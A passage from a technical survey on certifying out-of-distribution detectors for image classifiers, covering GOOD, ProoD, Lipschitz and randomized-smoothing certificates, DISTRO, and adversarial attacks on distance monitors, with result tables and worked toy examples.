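| SVHN, GOOD100 | 0.03 | 96.3% | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
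| CIFAR-10, GOOD80 | 0.01 | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.542 | 0.547 |

The guarantee is nearly perfect for house numbers, which look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10. The digit network averaged 27% confidence on handwritten letters, compared with 98% on digits, although its training data included no letters. But the bounds prove almost nothing once each pixel can change by 0.3.

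On CIFAR-10, a stronger guarantee makes detection of unaltered images worse. GOOD100 has an AUROC of 0.700, while a normally trained network reaches 0.843.

GOOD80 is still far more accurate than networks trained for provably robust classification. It reaches 90.1% on CIFAR-10, while Bitterwolf and colleagues cite 71.2% for interval training at a perturbation budget of 2/255, or about 0.008. A likely reason is that a classifier's output has to change somewhere between a cat and a dog, but can stay constant around images that belong to no class.

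### A certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

Interval bounds become loose in deep networks, so Bitterwolf and colleagues had to use shallow ones, which limits accuracy. Meinke and colleagues avoid this by bounding only a small second network. Their system, ProoD, combines an ordinary deep classifier with a discriminator that estimates the probability q(x) that an input is in-distribution. If p_in(y | x) is the classifier's probability for class y, the combined output is

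p(y | x) = q(x) × p_in(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) × 1/K

The second term gives every class the same probability if the input is unfamiliar. Since p_in(y | x) can't exceed 1, the confidence satisfies

c(x) ≤ q(x) + (1 − q(x))/K = 1/K + ((K − 1)/K) × q(x)

This limit grows with q(x). If interval bounds prove that q is at most Q everywhere within ε of an input, the confidence there is at most 1/K + ((K − 1)/K) × Q. For K = 10 and Q = 0.05, the limit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. The proof needs no bounds on the classifier, so it holds for a classifier of any size, even one that is completely wrong about the altered image.

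The discriminator has five layers. Training raises its output q on unaltered familiar images and lowers the upper bound Q on that output for OOD images. This training needs only one bound per image, whereas GOOD needs one for every pair of classes, or about 10,000 for 100 classes. When Meinke and colleagues tried GOOD on CIFAR-100 with its CIFAR-10 settings, accuracy stayed below 25%.

The same formula also limits confidence on familiar images. If the discriminator gives a familiar image q = 0.5, the combined confidence can't exceed 55%. Training gives familiar and OOD images equal weight, which tends to make q too low for a system that rarely receives OOD images. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant Δ to the discriminator's output before converting it to a probability, which multiplies the odds q/(1 − q) by e^Δ.

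For CIFAR-10 they used Δ = 3, which multiplies the odds by 20. This raises the cap on the familiar image from 55% to 96%, but it also raises Q from 0.05 to 0.51, so the proven limit on the OOD image rises from 14.5% to 56%. They tested several values of Δ on OOD training images and compared the results with outlier exposure, a standard method that trains the classifier to have low confidence on OOD images without proving that it stays low. Among the values that gave better detection of unaltered images than outlier exposure, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUROC.

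The table compares classifiers for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with the OOD images they used for ProoD, so its results differ from those in the earlier table.

| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: guaranteed | SVHN: AUROC | SVHN: guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.911 | 0 | 0.973 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | 87.4% | 0.767 | 0.471 | 0.908 | 0.434 |
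| GOOD100 | 87.0% | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.626 | 0.349 |
| Discriminator alone | none | 0.629 | 0.571 | 0.726 | 0.656 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.898 | 0.461 | 0.983 | 0.533 |

ProoD detects unaltered OOD images about as well as outlier exposure, and its guarantees are comparable to GOOD's. The discriminator is a poor detector by itself, but it has the strongest guarantees. In the combined system, the classifier catches most unaltered OOD images, and the discriminator limits how confident the system can be in an OOD image when an attacker fools the classifier.

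The guarantees are much weaker with 100 classes. A ProoD network for CIFAR-100 had an accuracy of 77.2%, and its guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-10 images was 0.173, compared with 0.766 without an attack. The guarantees were stronger on Restricted ImageNet, which contains full-size photographs of nine types of animal. A ProoD network for that dataset had an accuracy of 97.3%. Its guaranteed AUROC was 0.575 for flowers and 0.674 for aircraft, compared with 0.969 and 0.998 without an attack.

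Engineers who cannot retrain a classifier can also attach a discriminator to it. This never changes the predicted class, because the combined model scales all the class probabilities equally and adds the same amount to each. In the CIFAR-10 test, attaching the discriminator to an already trained outlier-exposure network gave a guaranteed AUROC of 0.447 for CIFAR-100 images, close to the 0.461 achieved when the classifier and discriminator were trained together.

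ProoD also corrects overconfidence far from the data. Training forces every weight in the discriminator's output layer to be negative. The features entering that layer come from a ReLU, so they are never negative. Each feature eventually either stays constant or grows as an input is scaled up, by Hein and colleagues' argument. If at least one grows, the discriminator's output falls without limit, q tends to 0 and the confidence tends to 1/K.

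For example, suppose the discriminator for the small network computes g = 5 − h1 − h2 and q = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). For 4u, q is 0.0004, and the combined confidence drops from 99.8% to 50.02%, close to 1/K for two classes. However, q is 0.86 for u and only 0.73 for the training input b, so this property doesn't help with unfamiliar inputs near the data. It also fails for (−1, 0) and its multiples, which turn both neurons off and leave q at 0.993. Meinke and colleagues ran 100 attacks on a trained discriminator to look for such directions and found none.

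### What the proofs are worth at a fixed threshold

Meinke and colleagues also set a single threshold at a 5% false-alarm rate and measured the share of OOD images that the monitor misses. The last column of the table gives the proven upper bound on the share that an attacker could get past the monitor.

| Monitor and training data | OOD images | Missed, unaltered | Missed after attacks | Proven maximum |
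|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 48.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ProoD, Restricted ImageNet | flowers | 18.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Discriminator, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 76.9% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| Discriminator, Restricted ImageNet | flowers | 59.2% | 65.0% | 65.2% |

Almost no OOD image has a stay-flagged guarantee from ProoD at this threshold. Tighter bounds would not help, because attacks did raise the images' confidence above the threshold. The threshold has to be low enough for 95% of familiar images to exceed it, while an attacker can raise an OOD image's confidence close to the limit that the discriminator sets. After the shift by Δ, that limit is often higher than the threshold. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC of about 0.5 therefore comes from comparisons with the more confident familiar images.

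Used alone, the discriminator provably flags about 35% of the flower images under any change within the budget, but it misses 59% of them when they are unaltered. An engineer could run both monitors and raise an alarm if either does. The combined monitor would keep the discriminator's guarantees and miss at most 18.5% of the unaltered flowers, but its false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%, which is one false alarm per second at ten frames a second.

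### Do the guarantees carry over to new kinds of images?

The limit on confidence is mathematically proven for each tested image, and an engineer can compute it for any new image, but it is not guaranteed in advance to be low. The guaranteed AUROC summarises these limits for one set of OOD images, and its value for another set can only be found by testing that set.

The evidence up to 2022 is encouraging but uneven. GOOD and ProoD both had guaranteed AUROCs well above 0 on most kinds of OOD images that they had not seen in training. ProoD for CIFAR-10 used OpenImages, a large collection of ordinary photographs, in training, and its guaranteed AUROC on held-out images from that collection was 0.477. On kinds of images it had not seen, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.461 for CIFAR-100, 0.583 for classrooms and 0.350 for uniform noise. When the perturbation budget was raised to 8/255, about three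 times the 0.01 used in training, the figure for CIFAR-100 was still 0.392.

The guaranteed AUROC depends on the choice of OOD training images. When Meinke and colleagues replaced OpenImages with 80 Million Tiny Images, it rose from 0.382 to 0.558 for smooth noise but fell from 0.583 to 0.476 for classrooms. An engineer who expects fog or a broken lens can't assume that a discriminator trained on holiday photographs will have useful bounds for the resulting images.

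### What verification tools can handle in 2026

Stronger verification methods than interval bounds exist, but they would hardly improve ProoD's guarantees. On the main OOD sets, its guaranteed and adversarial AUROCs differ by at most 0.014, so a perfect method could raise the guaranteed value by no more than that. The retrained GOOD80 has a larger gap on SVHN images, with a guaranteed AUROC of 0.434 and an adversarial AUROC of 0.768, and a better method might narrow it. Evidence from 2021 suggests that training for provability matters more than the verification method. Meinke and colleagues report that an advanced method gave significantly weaker guarantees for networks without such training than interval bounds gave for GOOD.

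In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare current tools on 3,373 main-track problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds neurons with linear functions instead of fixed intervals, and splits a problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It solved 3,164 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

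Two sets of problems, 400 in total, use residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. α,β-CROWN left only 209 problems unsolved in the whole track, so it must have solved at least 191 of these 400, each within a limit of 100 seconds. The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but in some of its 18 problems only a single pixel could change.

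Vision transformers are much harder to verify. The two in the competition have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. ViT-B, one of the networks in the distance-score comparisons, has about 86 million parameters.

Ladner and colleagues report a separate test of α,β-CROWN on networks trained for provability, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the tool proved correct classification for 66.0% of the images on a seven-layer network with 83.5% accuracy, and ran out of time on 6.6%. A wider version of the network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the tool proved correct classification for only 60.3% of the images and left 14.3% undecided. Proofs that can take minutes are too slow for a vehicle that processes ten frames a second, so these tools are useful before deployment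 rather than during a drive.

The proofs also depend on the software being correct. The competition's organisers counted one wrong result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The problems mostly concern classification and control, not OOD detection, so the results show what size of network the tools can handle but not how well they would certify a monitor.

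### Why a certified radius is not a familiarity score

Verification tools can also compute the certified radius, the largest budget at which a network's predicted class provably stays the same. This radius can be a misleading score for familiarity, because a network's predictions are not always more stable on familiar inputs. The small network is an example. If h1 and h2 are the class scores, the classes tie when x2 = 0, and the exact ℓ∞ radius equals x2 for the inputs below.

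| Input | Role | Exact radius | Radius from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | training | 0 | 0 |
| c | training | 0 | 0 |
| u | unfamiliar | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| b | training | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4u | unfamiliar, far away | 3 | 1.5 |

This score ranks 4u as the most familiar input and a and c as the least familiar. Interval bounds halve every radius but leave the order unchanged. This ordering has the same cause as softmax overconfidence.

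On real images, an input's distance to a change of class can still give some indication of whether the input is familiar, though Stoica and colleagues found this distance less useful when measured in pixel space than in the last hidden layer. A certified radius in pixel space is only a lower bound on the pixel distance, and it can be even less informative if the bound is loose.

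## Can a distance score carry its own certificate?

An engineer who knows the network's Lipschitz constant L can certify a distance score with almost no extra computation. Dividing the gap between the score and the threshold by L gives a radius within which the monitor's decision cannot change. For ordinary deep networks, the available bounds on L are usually so large that this radius is close to zero. Networks built to have L = 1 give useful radii on handwritten digits, but they barely separate familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones. Averaging a score over random noise can provide a certificate for any network, but it can take thousands of runs per input.

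### From score to radius

Let d(z) be the distance from a feature vector z to the closest stored training vector, t. For any other feature vector z′, the triangle inequality gives

d(z′) ≤ ‖z′ − t‖ ≤ ‖z′ − z‖ + ‖z − t‖ = ‖z′ − z‖ + d(z)

The same argument works with z and z′ swapped, so d changes by at most the distance between the two vectors. The Lipschitz constant in turn limits that distance to L times the change in the input. For the score s(x) = d(φ(x)), this means

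|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖

If s(x) is above τ, the monitor flags every input closer to x than (s(x) − τ)/L, which is a stay-flagged guarantee. If s(x) is at most τ, the same monitor raises no alarm on any input within (τ − s(x))/L of x, which is a no-alarm guarantee. The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour has the same property, because k stored vectors within r of z also lie within r + ‖z′ − z‖ of z′.

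In the small network, the weight matrix stretches every vector by a factor of √2, and ReLU never increases a distance, so L = √2 in the ℓ2 norm. The table uses the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and τ = 0.3.

| Input | Score | Decision | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 0 | silent | 0.21 |
| v | 0.141 | silent | 0.11 |
| u | 0.667 | alarm | 0.26 |

The radii for b and u add up to 0.47, the whole ℓ2 distance between the two inputs, so no method could make their total larger. Moving the threshold only shifts the border. With τ = 0.5, the radius of b grows to 0.35 and that of u shrinks to 0.12.

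Cheng's box monitor needed a range for every training input before deployment, and GOOD and ProoD needed OOD images for training. The Lipschitz certificate needs only L, and a vehicle could compute the radius for each camera frame as it arrives.

### Small variances and short feature vectors

The Mahalanobis distance is a Euclidean distance measured after multiplying the features by S^(−1/2), where S is the shared covariance matrix:

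d_c(x) = ‖S^(−1/2) (φ(x) − μ_c)‖

This multiplication stretches a vector by a factor of up to 1/√λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of S, the variance of the training features in the direction where they vary least. The constant of the whole score is therefore L/√λ, and taking the minimum over several classes doesn't increase it. In the small network λ = 2/9, so the constant is √2/√(2/9) = 3.

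At the earlier Mahalanobis threshold of 1.42, the monitor flags v with a radius of 0.005 and accepts u with a radius of 0.10. The three training inputs score 1.414, so their no-alarm radius is only 0.002. The Mahalanobis score measures distance from a mean, so a training input far from that mean can be close to the threshold. A nearest-neighbour monitor with k = 1 gives every training input a score of 0 and therefore a radius of τ/L.

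Real networks can have much smaller eigenvalues. If the variance in one direction is 0.0001, the Mahalanobis score can change 100 times as fast as the features. Adding 0.01 to every eigenvalue would reduce this factor to about 10, but it would also make the monitor less sensitive to unusual values in the directions where the training data hardly vary. The proof also requires a fixed covariance matrix, so it does not cover the score that Guo and colleagues proposed, which recomputes the matrix for each input.

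The squared distance that many papers use has no single Lipschitz constant, because its slope grows with the distance. An engineer who wants a certificate should take the square root first.

Normalising the features, the repair in Mahalanobis++, causes a different problem. The vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are 0.14 apart, but after division by their lengths they are 1.41 apart. In general, normalising can multiply the distance between two vectors of length at least r by up to 1/r. Within a budget ε, the features of x keep a length of at least ‖φ(x)‖ − Lε, so the constant for the normalised features is

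L / (‖φ(x)‖ − Lε)

as long as the denominator is positive. In the small network, dividing u by 10 leaves its normalised features and its score unchanged, but reduces its certified radius to a tenth. The single-coloured images that normalising helps to detect often have short feature vectors, so their certificates are likely to be among the weakest.

### Finding or enforcing the constant

A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known constants, describes this estimate as quick to compute but usually far too pessimistic. Suppose one layer multiplies two values by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the estimate is 100, but the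 two layers together leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

The product of the layers' largest singular values can also be exact. For ten layers with the small network's weights, it is (√2)^10 = 32, which is the true factor. Interval bounds were 32 times too wide for the same layers because, unlike singular values, they don't account for how a layer rotates its input.

A tighter estimate would solve only part of the problem, because the outputs of ordinary networks do change sharply under small changes to the input. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which a ResNet-56 scores its chosen class 10.2 above the runner-up. An ℓ2 change of about 0.07 removes this lead, so the lead falls by about 146 per unit of change. Distances between normalised feature vectors never exceed 2, so a distance score on such features with a constant of 146 could not have a certified radius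 above 0.014.

Transformers are even harder to certify. The attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so its slope has no upper limit over all possible inputs. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A useful certificate of this kind is therefore not yet feasible for the Swin and ViT-B networks in the distance-score comparisons.

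The alternative is to build a network from layers with a constant of at most 1. Most designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Engineers can enforce orthogonality in three ways:

1. Add a penalty to the training loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix. This brings W close to orthogonal but not exactly there.
2. Train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as exp(θ − θᵀ).
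3. Change the optimiser so that every training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Many of these networks replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the activations within small groups. Sorting preserves the length of the vector, whereas ReLU shortens it whenever it sets a negative value to zero.

Lowering the Lipschitz constant to 1 does not by itself enlarge the certified radius. Dividing the small network's weights by √2 makes them orthogonal, but it also reduces the score of u from 0.667 to 0.472 and the threshold from 0.3 to 0.212, so the certified radius is still 0.26. To enlarge the radius, training has to push familiar and unfamiliar inputs apart while keeping the constant fixed.

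In an example from Brau and colleagues, a classifier of this type with a constant of 1 has a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.24 for the image above. That is more than three times the size of the change that fooled the ResNet-56, but brightening every value of a 32 by 32 colour image by 0.0043, about one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, is enough to reach that radius. Brau and colleagues also cite evidence that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, and that artificially generated images have added up to 8%. LipNeXt, a 2026 design, extends the approach to models with a billion parameters.

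If L is too small, every certificate is invalid. This can happen when the largest singular value is computed with the power method, the usual choice, because it approaches the value from below and may be stopped too early. If L is 10% too low, each radius is 11% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flawed software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although a larger share had adversarial examples within that radius.

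### Training a network to output a distance

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can also replace the distance score instead of supplying its features. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train a network f to compute the signed distance to the edge of the region that contains the familiar data, with positive values inside the region and negative values outside. If the familiar data fill the interval from 0 to 2, the signed distance is 1 at the point 1, 0 at the edge and −3 at the point 5. The score of an input is s(x) = −f(x), and its certified radius is the difference between the score and the threshold.

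Training treats the problem as a classification between familiar inputs, labelled y = 1, and artificial unfamiliar ones, labelled y = −1. The loss for each input is

λ · max(0, m − y·f(x)) − y·f(x)

The first term, with weight λ, penalises inputs whose outputs are not at least a margin m on the correct side of zero. The second rewards pushing the outputs of the two groups apart. If the slope were unlimited, the outputs would grow without bound. With the slope limited to 1, the optimal network's output rises by exactly 1 for every unit of distance, which makes the output a distance. Béthune and colleagues prove that the ideal network equals the signed distance up to an offset of m, provided that the artificial inputs fill the space outside the familiar region except for a narrow gap of width 2m.

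Images drawn uniformly at random are almost all noise and hardly ever land near the edge of the familiar region, where the network most needs examples. The training procedure therefore moves them there:

1. Draw random images from the full range of pixel values.
2. Move each image along the gradient of f towards the level f = −m, just outside the current edge. The full step is −(f(z) + m)/‖∇f(z)‖² times the gradient, so with a gradient of length 1, m = 0.05 and f(z) = −0.8, the image moves by 0.75.
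3. Stop each image at a random point along the way, so that the examples also cover the space farther out.
4. Train f for a few steps on the familiar and artificial images, then start again with the new f.

Unlike GOOD and ProoD, this needs no collection of real OOD images.

Béthune and colleagues tested the method by treating one class of MNIST or CIFAR-10 as familiar and the other nine as unfamiliar. Their certified AUROC counts a pair of images as correctly ordered only if the scores differ by more than twice the radius, because an attacker may change both images. In the guaranteed AUROC of GOOD and ProoD, the attacker may change only the unfamiliar image.

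| Familiar class | No attack | ℓ2 radius 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.141 | 0.282 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.784 | 0.575 |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.962 |
| MNIST, digit 2 | 0.906 | 0.853 | 0.782 | 0.531 | 0.141 |
| CIFAR-10, average | 0.574 | 0.531 | 0.488 | 0.384 | 0.225 |

At the largest radius, AUROC barely drops for the digit 1 but loses most of its value for the digit 2. This is probably because people write a 1 in fewer ways, so the familiar region is smaller and the other digits lie farther from it. All of these radii are small. GOOD and ProoD use a budget of up to 0.01 per value, and covering every such change to a CIFAR-10 image would take an ℓ2 radius of 0.55.

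On unaltered digits, the signed-distance network does about as well as DeepSVDD, a common one-class detector that has no certificate and reaches an AUROC of 0.948. On CIFAR-10, DeepSVDD reaches 0.648 and the signed-distance network only 0.574, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. When Béthune and colleagues trained the network on pictures of cats and tested it on dogs, its AUROC barely exceeded 0.55.

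They attribute the weak detection partly to measuring Euclidean distance between pixels, which is a poor measure of familiarity for photographs. The same choice makes the certificate strong, because the score closely follows pixel distance. Training the signed-distance network on an ordinary classifier's features might detect more, but the certified radius would then apply to the features. Converting it to pixels means dividing by the classifier's Lipschitz constant L, which brings back the original problem.

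The method was more competitive on tables of numbers, where its average rank was 7.1 among 15 detectors, compared with 4.5 for the best. The constraint on the slope also matters in simple cases, since ordinary networks trained for the same task on two-dimensional toy data reached slopes between 27 and 1,421.

### A small constant does not prevent collapse

An upper bound on L does not rule out feature collapse. In the version of the small network where a third input, x3, has zero weight, L is still √2, so an accepted input keeps the same certificate when x3 changes from 0 to 1,000. A network that maps every input to the same features has L = 0 and an unlimited certified radius, but its monitor gives every input the same score.

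Large radii are therefore evidence of a good monitor only if the monitor also has a high detection rate on unaltered inputs. The signed-distance loss discourages collapse by rewarding a slope of 1. But that slope applies only in the direction towards or away from the edge, and a network that doesn't reach the ideal solution can still be flat in places.

### Averaging the score over noise

Randomized smoothing gives any network a known limit on its slope. Let h(x) be a score between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if a distance monitor flags x and 0 if it doesn't. The smoothed score H(x) is the average of h over copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value. In this example, H(x) is the share of noisy copies that the monitor flags.

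The certificate uses the probit function. For a probability p, probit(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p, so probit(0.5) = 0 and probit(0.1) = −1.28. Brau and colleagues restate a result from 2019 that holds for every h between 0 and 1, however irregular:

|probit(H(x′)) − probit(H(x))| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ / σ

An input with a smoothed score below τ therefore stays below it within an ℓ2 radius of

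σ · (probit(τ) − probit(H(x)))

For an in-distribution input with a smoothed score of 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. By symmetry, an unfamiliar input with a score of 0.9 stays flagged within the same radius.

In the worst case, h is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Suppose x lies on the 0 side, 0.32 from the boundary, and the noise carries a copy of x across with probability 10%. If an attacker moves x by 0.32 onto the boundary, half of its copies cross on average, so the average of h over the noise rises from 0.1 to 0.5. No other h with the same average at x gives a faster rise.

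A simpler bound uses the Lipschitz constant of H, which is √(2/π)/σ, or 3.2 for σ = 0.25. For H to rise from 0.1 to 0.5, its input would then have to change by at least 0.13. This bound is also valid, but the probit version gives a radius two and a half times as large.

Nobody can compute H exactly for a deep network, so an engineer estimates it from random copies and adds a safety margin for sampling error. If the average over 10,000 copies is 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, puts the true score below 0.119 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius falls from 0.32 to 0.30. With 100 copies, the upper limit is 0.286 and the radius is only 0.14. At ten frames a second, using 10,000 copies per frame requires 100,000 network runs per second.

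The certificate applies only to the smoothed score. The original monitor may still change its decision after a tiny perturbation, even at an input with a large certified radius. A vehicle that relies on the guarantee must therefore run the smoothed monitor while driving, with a threshold set using smoothed scores. Smoothing with more noise gives a larger radius for the same score, but it also hides the details that distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

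### DISTRO

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to a classifier's confidence. Its system, DISTRO, builds on ProoD. DISTRO adds noise to the image, then removes it with one step of a diffusion model, a network trained to reconstruct images from noise, before the image reaches the classifier. ProoD's discriminator still receives the original image, so its interval-bound guarantee still holds.

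Their theorem uses the simpler Lipschitz bound. If the smoothed confidence p is above 0.5, then within a radius of σ·probit(p) it stays below

p + √(2/π) · probit(p)

For p = 0.6, this limits the confidence to 0.80. For p above about 0.66, the limit exceeds 1, so it doesn't constrain the confidence. For p of 0.5 or less, the theorem gives no limit, even though low confidence is the desired result on an unfamiliar image. Franco and colleagues give these images a score of 0, the lowest confidence, when computing their ℓ2 version of the guaranteed AUROC. They also accept any radius above 0.

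That figure is therefore not a lower bound on the AUROC under attack. The probit inequality would be a better basis for such a bound, because it also covers low confidences. With their noise level of σ = 0.12, a smoothed confidence of 0.2 provably stays below 0.5 within a radius of 0.10.

The table gives averages over several OOD sets. The two ℓ∞ columns use a budget of 0.01.

| Training data and method | Accuracy | AUROC | Guaranteed, ℓ∞ | After attacks, ℓ∞ | Reported ℓ2 figure |
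|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | 95.5% | 0.988 | 0 | 0.379 | 0.469 |
| CIFAR-10, ATOM | 92.3% | 0.988 | 0 | 0.447 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10, ProoD | 95.5% | 0.987 | 0.596 | 0.642 | 0.524 |
| CIFAR-10, DISTRO | 95.5% | 0.987 | 0.595 | 0.832 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-100, ProoD | 76.8% | 0.909 | 0.377 | 0.438 | 0.428 |
| CIFAR-100, DISTRO | 76.8% | 0.909 | 0.375 | 0.628 | 0.594 |

ATOM's result is a warning about the last column. It has the best ℓ2 figure, but attacks reduce its AUROC to 0.447.

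DISTRO's guaranteed AUROC in the ℓ∞ norm is only slightly lower than ProoD's, because the proof still relies on the discriminator. DISTRO is more resistant to attacks, but nobody has proved this gain. The gain was also smaller when Franco and colleagues retrained the methods on the same type of network and the same OOD images. In that comparison, the AUROC after attacks rose from 0.646 to 0.717 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.492 to 0.519 on CIFAR-100.

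The denoiser helps the classifier much more. Under attacks with a budget of 2/255, ProoD correctly classified 2.7% of familiar CIFAR-10 images, while DISTRO correctly classified 73.3%.

Later tests suggest caution about denoising as a defence. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) placed a diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2, a large vision transformer, and tried four tasks. Strong noise stopped every attack they tested, but it reduced performance on unaltered images by 14 to 33% on three tasks and by up to 57% on depth estimation. Weak noise did no harm but protected poorly, with accuracy of 46.3% under one attack and 2.2% under a stronger one. These tests did not include OOD detection, but they show how much a robustness figure can depend on the choice of attack.

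### Certified detectors for related problems

Two papers from 2026 use Lipschitz constants to certify detectors, but neither certifies a distance score for unfamiliar images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, detect familiar images that an attacker has altered to change the predicted class. They start from the margin q(x), the gap between the two highest class scores. Suppose an attacker changes x into x̂ and the predicted class changes from y to k. The score of k minus the score of y is at most −q(x) before the attack and at least q(x̂) after it. For a network with constant L, this difference can change by at most √2·L times the size of the perturbation, so

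q(x̂) + q(x) ≤ √2 · L · ‖x̂ − x‖

Since q(x) is never negative, a detector that flags every input with a margin of at most √2·L·ε catches every successful attack within the budget ε. In the small network, with h1 and h2 as class scores and ε = 0.5, such a detector would flag a, c and v, whose margins are 0, 0 and 0.2. It would accept b, u and 4u, whose margins are 2, 1.5 and 6. It is no use as an OOD monitor here because it flags two of the three training inputs but neither u nor 4u.

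For a network built so that L = 1, Zhang and colleagues certify that their detector catches every successful attack within the budget. For ordinary networks, they replace L with a local estimate. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors then rejected every attack they tried, but the proof covered only 62 to 82% of those attacks. Checking whether the proof applies requires the unaltered image, which a deployed detector doesn't have. At a budget of 0.5, one detector also falsely rejected 93.6% of unaltered images, and 32.2% after the classifier was adversarially trained.

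*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (Diop and Plantevit, 2026) introduces DIFFINT, a system for tables of numbers, such as payment records. DIFFINT describes each record by how well it fits a set of learned boxes with soft edges, reconstructs the record from that description, and uses the reconstruction error as the score. Records far outside all the boxes get almost the same description wherever they lie, so their reconstructions are all close to one fixed point. If the reconstruction function has a known Lipschitz constant, the error for such a record is provably at least the average distance per feature from the record to that point, minus a small correction.

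This certificate sets a minimum score for a whole region of unfamiliar inputs, whereas the other certificates cover only the surroundings of one input. But the region is narrow, because an input must lie above all the boxes or below all of them in every feature that the boxes restrict. Diop and Plantevit acknowledge that a typical anomaly has only a few abnormal features, and the proof gives no minimum score for such anomalies. DIFFINT had the best average rank among 23 detectors on 48 datasets, but the tested version has no enforced constant in its reconstruction part and therefore no certificate.

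## What do deliberate perturbations do to distance monitors?

An attacker who accounts for a distance monitor can usually evade it. In tests from 2020, changing each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 made a Mahalanobis monitor miss most unfamiliar images. Training on perturbed images makes monitors harder to fool, at least on small photographs, but it usually makes them less accurate on unaltered images and doesn't guarantee that they will resist untested attacks.

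### The attacker's goals and knowledge

An attacker may want an out-of-distribution input to pass as familiar, so that the classifier gives it a known label. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, give the example of a mailbox that a car's monitor accepts and its classifier then labels as a stop sign. An attacker may also want a familiar input to raise an alarm, so that the car rejects a real stop sign and doesn't stop. A stay-flagged guarantee rules out the mailbox attack, and a no-alarm guarantee rules out the stop-sign attack, as long as the perturbation is within the guarantee's budget.

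Most tests assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Real attackers often know less, but a monitor that withstands every white-box attack within that limit also withstands theirs. Attackers who don't know about the monitor can only target the classifier, while adaptive attackers, who do, also take the monitor's score into account.

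The result also depends on which images the attacker may change. If the attacker may change both familiar and OOD images, every comparison between the two involves two adversarial perturbations, which in effect doubles the budget. An AUROC below 0.5 then means the attacker has reversed the order of most pairs.

### Why a failed attack proves little

In the small network, a nearest-neighbour monitor with τ = 0.3 flags u, and its certificate guarantees that it will still flag u after any ℓ2 change of up to 0.26. If a tester changes only x2, the score never drops below 0.57, so the monitor still flags the input however large the change. But moving u straight towards the training input b gets it past the monitor as soon as the change exceeds 0.26.

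A successful attack proves that the monitor's true radius is no larger than the change it used, while a failed attack proves only that this particular change doesn't work. Attacks give an upper bound on the radius, and certificates give a lower bound. The two bounds meet at 0.26 for u, but for deep networks the gap between them is usually wide. Similarly, an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate because, as Chen and colleagues point out, finding the exact rate would mean checking every possible perturbation.

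### Early tests of softmax and distance monitors

Chen and colleagues trained networks on German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tested each with six sets of OOD images. They attacked the familiar and the OOD images, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 (about 0.004). The table shows the share of OOD images that each monitor missed when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar images.

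| Training data | Monitor | Missed, unaltered | Missed, attacked | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Softmax confidence | 1.1% | 97.6% | 0.985 | 0.733 |
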